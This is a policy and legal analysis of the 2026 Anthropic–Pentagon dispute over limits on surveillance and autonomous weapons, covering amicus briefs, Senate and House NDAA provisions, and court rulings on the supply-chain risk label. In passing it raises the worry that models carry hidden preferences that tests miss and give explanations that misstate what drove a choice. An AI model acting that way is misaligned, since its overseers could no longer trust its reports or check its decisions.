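In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) gives his own reason for supporting the surveillance limit. He thinks the effort of collating everything the government holds on a person is itself a protection, and he would accept a less efficient government to preserve it. He does not want fully autonomous weapons to exist, with one possible exception for a missile already in the air that people could not react to in time.

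A group of Catholic moral theologians also defended both limits, which they said reflected "caution, not defiance". The ACLU and CDT concentrated on surveillance.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE (2026), joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups in arguing that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards because Anthropic expressed its values through them. This free-speech argument would apply equally to a developer whose limits were foolish.

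The retired officers were mainly defending the military's relationship with industry. Newsday counted 22 former high-ranking officials in the group, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They told the court that civilian leaders were misusing national security powers to retaliate against a company, and that this could leave troops without access to the best technology. Gizmodo reported that former CIA director Michael Hayden and others had signed a separate letter protesting that such designations exist to stop infiltration by foreign adversaries. An officer could share these objections to how the Pentagon treated a supplier and still want Claude in autonomous weapons.

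In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four business associations raised a similar worry, warning that technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding. Microsoft (2026), which builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon, wanted a pause and a negotiated settlement. It also said AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or create a situation in which "autonomous machines could independently start a war". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's ban, since a drone that selects its own targets in an existing war would not violate it.

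Four human rights and technology groups, supporting neither party, argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because people did not have enough time to judge whether the targets it selected were lawful. If they are right, both companies have set their limits in the wrong place, since a human who approves targets too quickly provides little protection. One of the four, the Abolitionist Law Center (2026), said neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves the safe or lawful use of AI-assisted targeting".

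### Unelected executives and the shortage of suppliers

The Pentagon's defenders say that developers who set such limits are making defence policy without having been elected. Supporters of the limits usually answer that any seller may decline a sale. Amodei called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's "prerogative", and his lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was not trying to force the military to do business with it. Many of the company's supporters agree that the military may choose its contractors. The Society for the Rule of Law quotes a brief in which former national security officials accept that the government may drop Anthropic if it prefers a different product. On this view, Anthropic was deciding what it would sell, and Hegseth cancelled its 2025 contract as a result.

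This answer works well when the customer can switch suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon could not easily switch, because Claude was the only AI system able to operate in its classified cloud. Microsoft told the California court that, given the "uniqueness" of Anthropic's products, some contractors might need waivers or contract changes if they had to work without those products. Until a replacement is ready, such a supplier's terms work much like a national rule, even if the supplier wants only to control its own product.

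The problem grows if several suppliers refuse together. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Newswav. OpenAI also said that several other frontier developers generally shared its red lines. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all joined Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had none of its four original developers for these uses, and a few executives would have decided a question on which Congress had not legislated.

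The signatories had a practical reason to want a joint refusal, because one company's refusal does little if a competitor takes the contract. But a more effective refusal is harder to defend as an ordinary business decision. The companies did not act together, and by May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks. Moving the work to them took longer, so Anthropic's terms may have constrained the military for some months, but they did not give the company lasting control over policy.

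The government still has options when suppliers are scarce. Congress can legislate, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic before they chose the designation.

The Pentagon is a very large customer that can punish companies, and a company's right to decline a sale means less if declining puts the rest of its business at risk. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the majority's ruling would make Anthropic's replacement choose between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and "being designated a national security threat".

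## The case for limits written by Congress

Some people on each side of the dispute would accept rules from Congress. Thayer, who defended the Pentagon, told companies worried about surveillance to take their case to Congress, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI. By mid-June 2026, six Democratic senators had introduced five bills on military AI, and the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee had included much of one bill in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The premise of these bills is that limits on autonomous weapons should be set in public law rather than by a company's terms or a secretary's policy.

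### What a law could do that a contract cannot

A contract binds only the supplier and customer who sign it, whereas a law would apply whichever model the Pentagon chose, so no company would lose business to a less cautious competitor. A law would also limit what the Pentagon could do under contracts already signed, without changing the "lawful use" wording it fought for, because a use that Congress prohibits is no longer lawful.

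A law is also harder to change than an internal policy such as Directive 3000.09. On 4 June Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The next day, President Trump ordered the Directive's revision in a memorandum that told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. If Kelly's language became law, the revised Directive would have to comply with it.

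O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, quote another reason from Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who said the public and US allies were worried about autonomous systems killing civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Investigators know whom to question when a person chooses a target, but when software chooses it, the officer, the programmer and the supplier can each blame the others. A contract between two of them does not settle who is accountable to the public.

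The AI provisions were also part of a wider struggle between Congress and the Pentagon. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees much of both chambers' defence bills as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after arguments about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Kelly voted against the committee bill even though it contained his provision. He said "We cannot write them another blank check," and objected to the bill's cost and the administration's conduct over Iran.

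The NDAA is the obvious bill for such limits because Congress passes one every year, while most other bills fail. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress has used it before to limit the executive and to start major programmes. One was the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

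Congress can also pass a law that decides very little. The fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing its AI models but set no performance thresholds. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool in one small headquarters might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. Such a law leaves the standard to the secretary, an arrangement that supporters of congressional limits want to change.

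### How the bills differ

Kelly worked with Representative Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. The other Senate bills came from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Adam Schiff of California and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and jointly from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that drafts the Senate's defence spending bill.

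The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, so the table covers the Coons–Reed bill and the committee text together. Gillibrand's bill is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Schiff's is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

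| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, 2 June | Same approval rules for autonomous weapons and for AI that recommends targets | High-consequence use; the Arms Control Association reports a ban on AI in targeting | AI analysis of people inside the US needs senior approval | Written approval from a top official, then notice to Congress |
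| Kelly–Subramanyam, 4 June | People must be able to supervise and stop the weapon, as far as "practicable" | No specific rule | No specific rule | The Pentagon's testing director certifies weapons that can work without supervision |
| Schiff, 8 June | One commander answers for each engagement; a drone that loses contact may not choose new targets | A person stays in the chain of decisions | Bans on profiling people for exercising their rights and on tracking them without a warrant | Three senior officials approve before development and again before fielding |
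| Coons–Reed, 8 June, and committee text, 10 June | Human judgment, means of stopping the weapon, fail-safes and records | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | Less specific than Schiff's bans | The Pentagon's review becomes law, with added testing standards |

The bills cover different software. Kelly's bill uses the Directive's definition, under which an autonomous weapon can "select and engage" targets. Schiff's uses "identify, select, or engage", so a weapon that does only one of these could qualify. Its main rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets. But the software has to be part of a weapon system, and a program that produces target lists on a headquarters computer might not count as part of one.

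Gillibrand's bill deals with that program directly. It classes as "high-consequence" any AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that combines intelligence or recommends targets. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the application, reviewed its legality, documented its weaknesses and prepared a fallback. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed that category of application, or within 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances. These rules would probably have covered Claude's work in the Iran war, which needed no senior approval under the Directive.

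Schiff's bill is the most detailed about responsibility. For each engagement or class of engagements, the Pentagon would have to identify the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, and that officer would be accountable no matter how much the AI contributed. The bill would also hold weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the current leadership could not weaken the standard by rewriting the principles.

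On surveillance, Schiff's proposal would close much of the gap that Amodei complained about. The Pentagon would need a warrant or similar legal authority to use AI to track the location of anyone in the United States with purchased data. The ban covers the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of a use, so it would also apply to unintentional surveillance, unlike OpenAI's contract. But some of the bans are very broad. The ban on inferring a person's religion or ethnicity is not limited to Americans, and an analyst studying a foreign militia may need to make such inferences.

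According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. That is clearly true of Schiff's bill but not of Kelly's, which has no surveillance provision. By taking the Coons–Reed approach, the committee did more to address Anthropic's first exception, autonomous weapons, than its second.

### What the Senate committee approved

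The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to its summary, the AI section would put into law the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, along with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports.

**Human judgment.** The Pentagon would have to ensure that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This phrase comes from the Directive, and the Arms Control Association says it has never been clearly defined. The committee adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase from Kelly's bill. In the bill, it means that a person can understand the situation in which the weapon is operating, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure that its use is legal. Like the Directive, this does not require anyone to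 approve each attack.

**Intervention and fail-safes.** Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, and the system must give them enough information to do so. It must also have fail-safes that let a person take manual control. Kelly's bill lists situations that call for this, such as an enemy jamming the system or feeding it false signals.

Kelly's bill would require the system to keep the data and logic behind its selection of targets. It would also preserve a record of the operators' actions, so that investigators could later check whether the engagement followed the rules. Without such records, an officer who approved a bad target could blame the software, and nobody could show what the software had displayed.

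The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, would have to ensure that systems perform as expected against an enemy who adapts. Kelly's more detailed bill would have independent testers try to deceive the weapon and would require new tests after any significant software update. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee's text does not directly address the Directive's waiver for urgent military need. It is unclear whether the waiver would survive alongside the new standards.

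The Pentagon would keep an incident repository of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly modelled his version on aviation safety, where pilots report close calls so that others can learn from them before a fatal accident. It would include cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. His bill would also let operators report doubts about a weapon "without fear of reprisal".

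Such records could, for example, help explain a strike in Iran in which a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who put much more of the blame on the Maven Smart System and the officials behind it. By Baker's account, Maven relied on old information, since the building had not been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound since 2016 at the latest. Targeting records could show whether he is right, though they would not by themselves have updated the database.

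**Nuclear launch.** The text would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. Pentagon officials already say that a person will remain in the loop for these decisions, so the ban would make their stated policy legally binding. It would still allow AI to warn of an attack or help choose targets, and a president with minutes to decide might rely heavily on both. Schiff's wording is broader, because it keeps a person in the chain for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions.

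### A targeting agent under these rules

In a hypothetical case that the committee's text would permit, an officer orders an AI agent to destroy mobile missile launchers in a 20-kilometre square over the next two hours. The agent studies video from a dozen armed drones, decides which vehicles are launchers and tells the drones to attack. Nobody approves the individual targets, so the system is an autonomous weapon.

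It could still pass. An operator watches the video, sees why the agent has marked each vehicle, and has 30 seconds to cancel an attack. If the radio link fails, the drones stop attacking and fly home. The agent stores the images it used and the operator's actions. Pentagon testers have tried it against decoys, jamming and civilian lorries, and senior Pentagon officials have approved it.

Small changes would make it fail. If the drones fired half a second after the agent chose a target, the operator would have no real chance to press the cancel button. If the agent stored only coordinates, investigators could not find out why it had attacked a particular lorry. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what actually produced its choice, so a record of "logic" would have to include the inputs and settings that testers need to rerun the decision.

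The hardest case is a drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses contact with its operator. Militaries want autonomy largely because enemies jam radio links, so a drone that returns to base when jammed loses much of its value. Schiff's bill would bar a drone that has lost contact from attacking any target a person had not already selected. Kelly's bill is much weaker on this point because it requires fail-safes only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that manual control is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a radio link. If the final law keeps these qualifications, they will matter more than the number of safeguards it lists.

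If the agent instead only compiles a list of 100 launchers and an officer approves them all in a minute, the Directive requires no senior review. Yet the officer spent less than a second on each target, while the operator of the autonomous version had 30 seconds. None of the safeguards that the Arms Control Association lists sets a minimum time for a decision. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and reject a recommendation. Making that test compulsory would address the rushed approvals that human rights groups complained about in the Anthropic case.

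### Whether the text permits too much

Critics of autonomous weapons can object that the committee should have banned them instead of regulating them. The Arms Control Association says the committee's text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and quotes the text's instruction to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The text would allow the launcher-hunting agent, which Anthropic's contract would have ruled out, once the Pentagon had tested and approved it.

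Others think the congressional proposals do too little to protect civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still calling for robust rules in the final NDAA. Kelly's bill would create a Pentagon office to prevent and investigate civilian harm throughout the targeting process, whether or not AI is involved.

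The committee's defenders can reply that these weapons are already legal, so putting the Directive's review into law would permit nothing new and would stop a future secretary from abolishing the review. This is a good answer to people who want better testing, but it offers little to those who think a machine should never decide to kill, because a law that describes how to approve autonomous weapons makes it harder to argue that they are unacceptable in principle.

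Kelly's bill is also weak on enforcement. It bars the Pentagon from fielding some weapons without a certificate but sets no penalty for doing so, and most of the other duties it imposes end in a report or briefing to Congress. It requires the certificate only for a weapon that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so the Pentagon might avoid the requirement by assigning a supervisor to the launcher-hunting agent, even if that person had little to do.

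### Whether it would slow the military

The opposite objection is that these rules would delay weapons that troops need. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days, and a realistic test of a weapon can easily take longer than that. If each new model counts as a significant change, the military could spend most of its time testing software that the developer has already replaced.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, just as the committee wants to give the office more work. A smaller office could take longer to test each weapon or test each one less thoroughly. Congress can reject the cut, so this is partly a problem that legislators can solve themselves. If they don't, the testing standards will provide less assurance than they appear to.

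A better reason for caution is that a rule suited to today's models may make little sense in three years, and amending a law takes longer than revising a directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest preserving some power to waive the rules, or letting them expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. Expiry would keep the law up to date if Congress could agree on a replacement, but otherwise the limits would lapse and leave only the Pentagon's own policy.

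The rest of the committee's bill shows that the senators who voted for it wanted the military to use more autonomous systems and to be able to control them. Breaking Defense reports that the bill also directs the Pentagon to build an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed". The Senate Armed Services Committee lists over $1 billion more for uncrewed vessels and permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee also wants security standards for agents and a study of whether troops who rely on AI are losing essential skills.

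### What the final NDAA keeps

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such motions need 60 votes. The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the negotiators then worked from that version and the Senate committee's draft, which the full Senate had not passed.

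The House draft left the Pentagon to write most of the rules, while the Senate committee wrote more of them itself. A section of the House Armed Services Committee text called "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" required the Pentagon to rewrite its policy within a year. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that House members also wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because they were worried about AI generating target lists. The House draft therefore covered more staff work than the Directive does.

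On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text. Its announcement does not list the provisions that survived. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported that the compromise sets no limits on the war with Iran. This does not directly affect the AI rules, but it means the bill failed to restrain the executive on one of the issues that had most angered its critics. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released separate versions that still differed.

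The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has several sections on autonomy in its first two titles, which deal with procurement and research. These sections concern particular equipment and include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan for drone-based reconnaissance units. They do not include the Senate's general framework for human judgment or the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

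The negotiators may still have kept both. The House had put its own policy section in Title XV, on cyberspace, and a compromise on human judgment could well be there too. It is unconfirmed whether the provisions on human judgment, fail-safes, targeting records and the incident repository survived. When the committees released the text, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

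If the framework becomes law, "any lawful use" will include only those autonomous weapons that meet standards set by Congress. Otherwise, the limits will still depend on the Directive.

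## Whether a developer's restrictions make it a supply-chain risk

Two federal courts had to decide the dispute while Congress was still drafting rules for military AI. They applied two procurement laws that Congress had passed years before the Pentagon bought its first frontier model. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products create a "supply chain risk". The judges disagreed about whether that phrase can describe an American company that openly refuses to allow certain uses of its software.

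### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2011. A Senate committee had worried that the globalisation of the computer industry left defence systems open to attack through "counterfeit or malicious code" in components. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later noted.

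The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and extends a similar power to the heads of other agencies. Its purpose is disputed. The D.C. Circuit's majority described it as a way to keep agencies from using information technology that poses a risk to national security, which could include a product with no hidden flaw. Anthropic argued that Congress was guarding against hostile states "and other bad actors", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

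| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect of the act | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a product or its data |
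| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information-technology products more generally |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, with a chance to reply, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
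| What the agency may do | Exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for the protected systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

Section 3252 has other safeguards instead of advance notice. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

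Hegseth used both laws on 3 March. Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit may review an action under § 4713.

### Applying the definition to a model that refuses tasks

A model might refuse an officer's request to take control of a group of armed drones because its developer trained it to refuse. The § 4713 definition of supply-chain risk begins with the risk that "any person may" take certain actions. "Any person" includes companies and is not limited to foreign or hostile ones, and "may" covers acts that have not happened yet.

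The definition then lists four acts. A developer that tells its customer about the refusal in advance is hardly committing sabotage. The refusal might be an "unwanted function", but it counts only if the developer introduced it "maliciously". A developer also cannot extract data if it cannot see the customer's prompts, and Anthropic could not see them with Claude Gov. The last act is to "otherwise manipulate" the product, which could mean either tampering with it or controlling how it works. Training a model to refuse is not tampering, but it easily fits the second meaning, because training is how a developer controls what the model does.

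The manipulation must affect the product's design, integrity, operation or another stage of its life, and training clearly affects the design. Finally, the person must act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use. The refusal denies the officer a function. A developer could argue that "so as to" requires a purpose, not just a result, but this would not help much, because the purpose of the training was to make the model refuse.

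The definition fits less well with the two restrictions disputed by Anthropic and the Pentagon. For military users, these were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A customer's promise not to use a product in a certain way does not change the product. The Pentagon therefore needed to connect the contract to the software, for example by citing the fear that Anthropic would train its preferences into the next version.

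A broad reading of "manipulate" also covers many other companies. Frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs classifiers that can block requests during military use. If all of this is manipulation, almost every developer meets the definition, and the only real limits on the Pentagon are the required findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would suffice.

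### The March injunction and the April refusal

Lin ruled first, granting a preliminary injunction on 26 March. This is an order that protects one side while a case continues. To get one, the plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm in the meantime that money could not easily repair. In her order, available in full in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin placed the case within "an important public debate", but she did not have to decide whether Claude was ready for autonomous weapons.

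She stopped the government from carrying out President Trump's instruction to every agency, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction.

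Lin had no power over the § 4713 designation. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it while the case was pending, but on 8 April Judges Henderson, Katsas and Neomi Rao refused after comparing the harm to each side. Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", they wrote, while a suspension would have meant "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The designation stayed in force, so contractors still could not use Anthropic's models in defence work, MeriTalk reported.

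The judges had decided only who should bear the risk of waiting for a final decision, and they shortened the wait by scheduling a hearing for 19 May. Blanche, the acting attorney general, was therefore premature in calling the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News reported. However, one sentence from the judges foreshadowed the final decision. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes them identifying a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. The central constitutional question in both courts became whether he had acted because of that refusal or because the company had criticised him in public.

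### Judge Lin's August judgment

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim. She ruled without a trial, which a judge may do when the two sides do not dispute any fact that matters.

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in § 3252. Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an operational veto, and that this alone triggered the definition. Lin answered that the law concerns an adversary's covert acts or hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. The government also argued that Anthropic's hostility might turn into sabotage, but she found nothing to explain how months of "cordial" negotiations would lead to that. Many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and in her view Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained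 its refusal. She called the government's interpretation "breathtakingly broad" because it would let a secretary apply the label to any supplier he found difficult to trust.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss a milder measure. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed its rule to reflect this.

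Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext, mainly because of the order of events. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael wrote the analysis the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would have written this to a company he had just called an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth had also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

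The government could reply that a supplier may be both valuable and risky, and that a signed deal might have removed the risk. This explains the email better than the rest. If new contract terms could have solved the problem, Hegseth was wrong when he said that no less intrusive measure was available.

**Free speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speaking on matters of public concern. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

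Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also asked a government lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

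**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to object before the government takes away a legal right. Damage to reputation alone doesn't trigger this protection, but Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for government work, and Lin held that the two together were sufficient. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models before Hegseth acted on the belief that it did.

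The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's only significant defeat was on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority.

The best argument against Lin's judgment is that future models might have hidden preferences that the Pentagon's tests miss. Justice Department lawyers had told her that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin replied that the danger was not urgent because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, but that does not rule out a hidden preference. Thayer, writing for AFPI the next day, agreed with her that the words "national security" should not end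 judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier creates for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's September decision

The May hearing had gone badly for Anthropic. Katsas asked its lawyer to set aside any kill switch and consider a simpler worry, that the model "is unpredictable", Axios reported. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation, as § 4713 required, and reaffirmed it. To protect its position, Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two petitions.

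On 25 September Katsas and Rao rejected both petitions. Henderson dissented.

The majority began with ordinary dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a phrase that CCIA quotes. If software doesn't carry out a commander's order, the commander has the same problem whether the developer is a foreign spy or an American acting on conscience.

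The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" that Anthropic does this. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a set of principles, which it calls a constitution, covering matters such as privacy, political freedom and avoiding harm. Claude had refused tasks for government users, and the question about the Venezuela operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority did not have to find that Anthropic could access a model the military was already running, so the California evidence that had seriously undermined Michael's memorandum mattered much less in Washington.

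Much of the majority's evidence would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. Only the disagreement over Venezuela was specific to Anthropic, and it consisted of one reported remark to a contractor. The majority's conclusion makes more sense as a decision about who should judge the evidence. In the majority's view, courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses a threat to national security, and balancing the risks of a new technology is Hegseth's job. Lin had also accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but she first required some concrete reason to expect sabotage.

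On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 allows notice to follow the decision when the matter is urgent. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself, dated 3 March, until 19 March. There is also some reason to doubt that the Pentagon reconsidered the decision with an open mind, since Hegseth had ended his February post with "This decision is final".

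On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. On this view, a supplier may freely criticise the "any lawful use" policy, but the First Amendment does not protect it from the consequences of rejecting the policy in a contract.

The government's arguments in California give mixed support to the view that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Its claim that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment fits the account that the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted. But in a filing from about the same time, it wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as an admission that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion. If she was right, the refusal cannot have been the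 whole reason for the exclusion.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed only about the meaning of § 4713. If Anthropic's conduct was not a supply-chain risk under the statute, the exclusion was unlawful, and she did not need to decide whether it also violated the Constitution.

In May, Law & Crime reported that the dissenting judge could not "for the life of me" see "any evidence of maliciousness". Her dissent applies the same rules of interpretation as the majority opinion, along with the law's history, and reaches the opposite result. She concluded that Congress was addressing "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic does not fit this description, since it had put its restrictions in the contract and the Pentagon had worked with those restrictions for two years.

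The wording gives her considerable support. Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. If manipulation meant any control over how a product works, it would already cover sabotage and malicious functions, and Congress would hardly have needed to list them.

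Some textual arguments also support the majority. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which may imply that the others do not require malice. It also used "any person" in 2018, after using "an adversary" in the earlier law. But that change does not clarify what counts as sabotage, and may only have widened the group of possible saboteurs to include, for example, a disloyal American employee.

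Henderson was also concerned that, by the logic of the majority's definition, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A statute about risk normally requires an official to estimate how likely something is. Under the majority's definition, there is little left to estimate because the contractor has already stated in its terms what it will do.

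Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Henderson about the history and argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats in its own words. The case is close on the text alone, but Henderson's interpretation is more convincing given the law's purpose, because it explains why Congress let agencies skip the usual protections for suppliers.

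### How both rulings can stand

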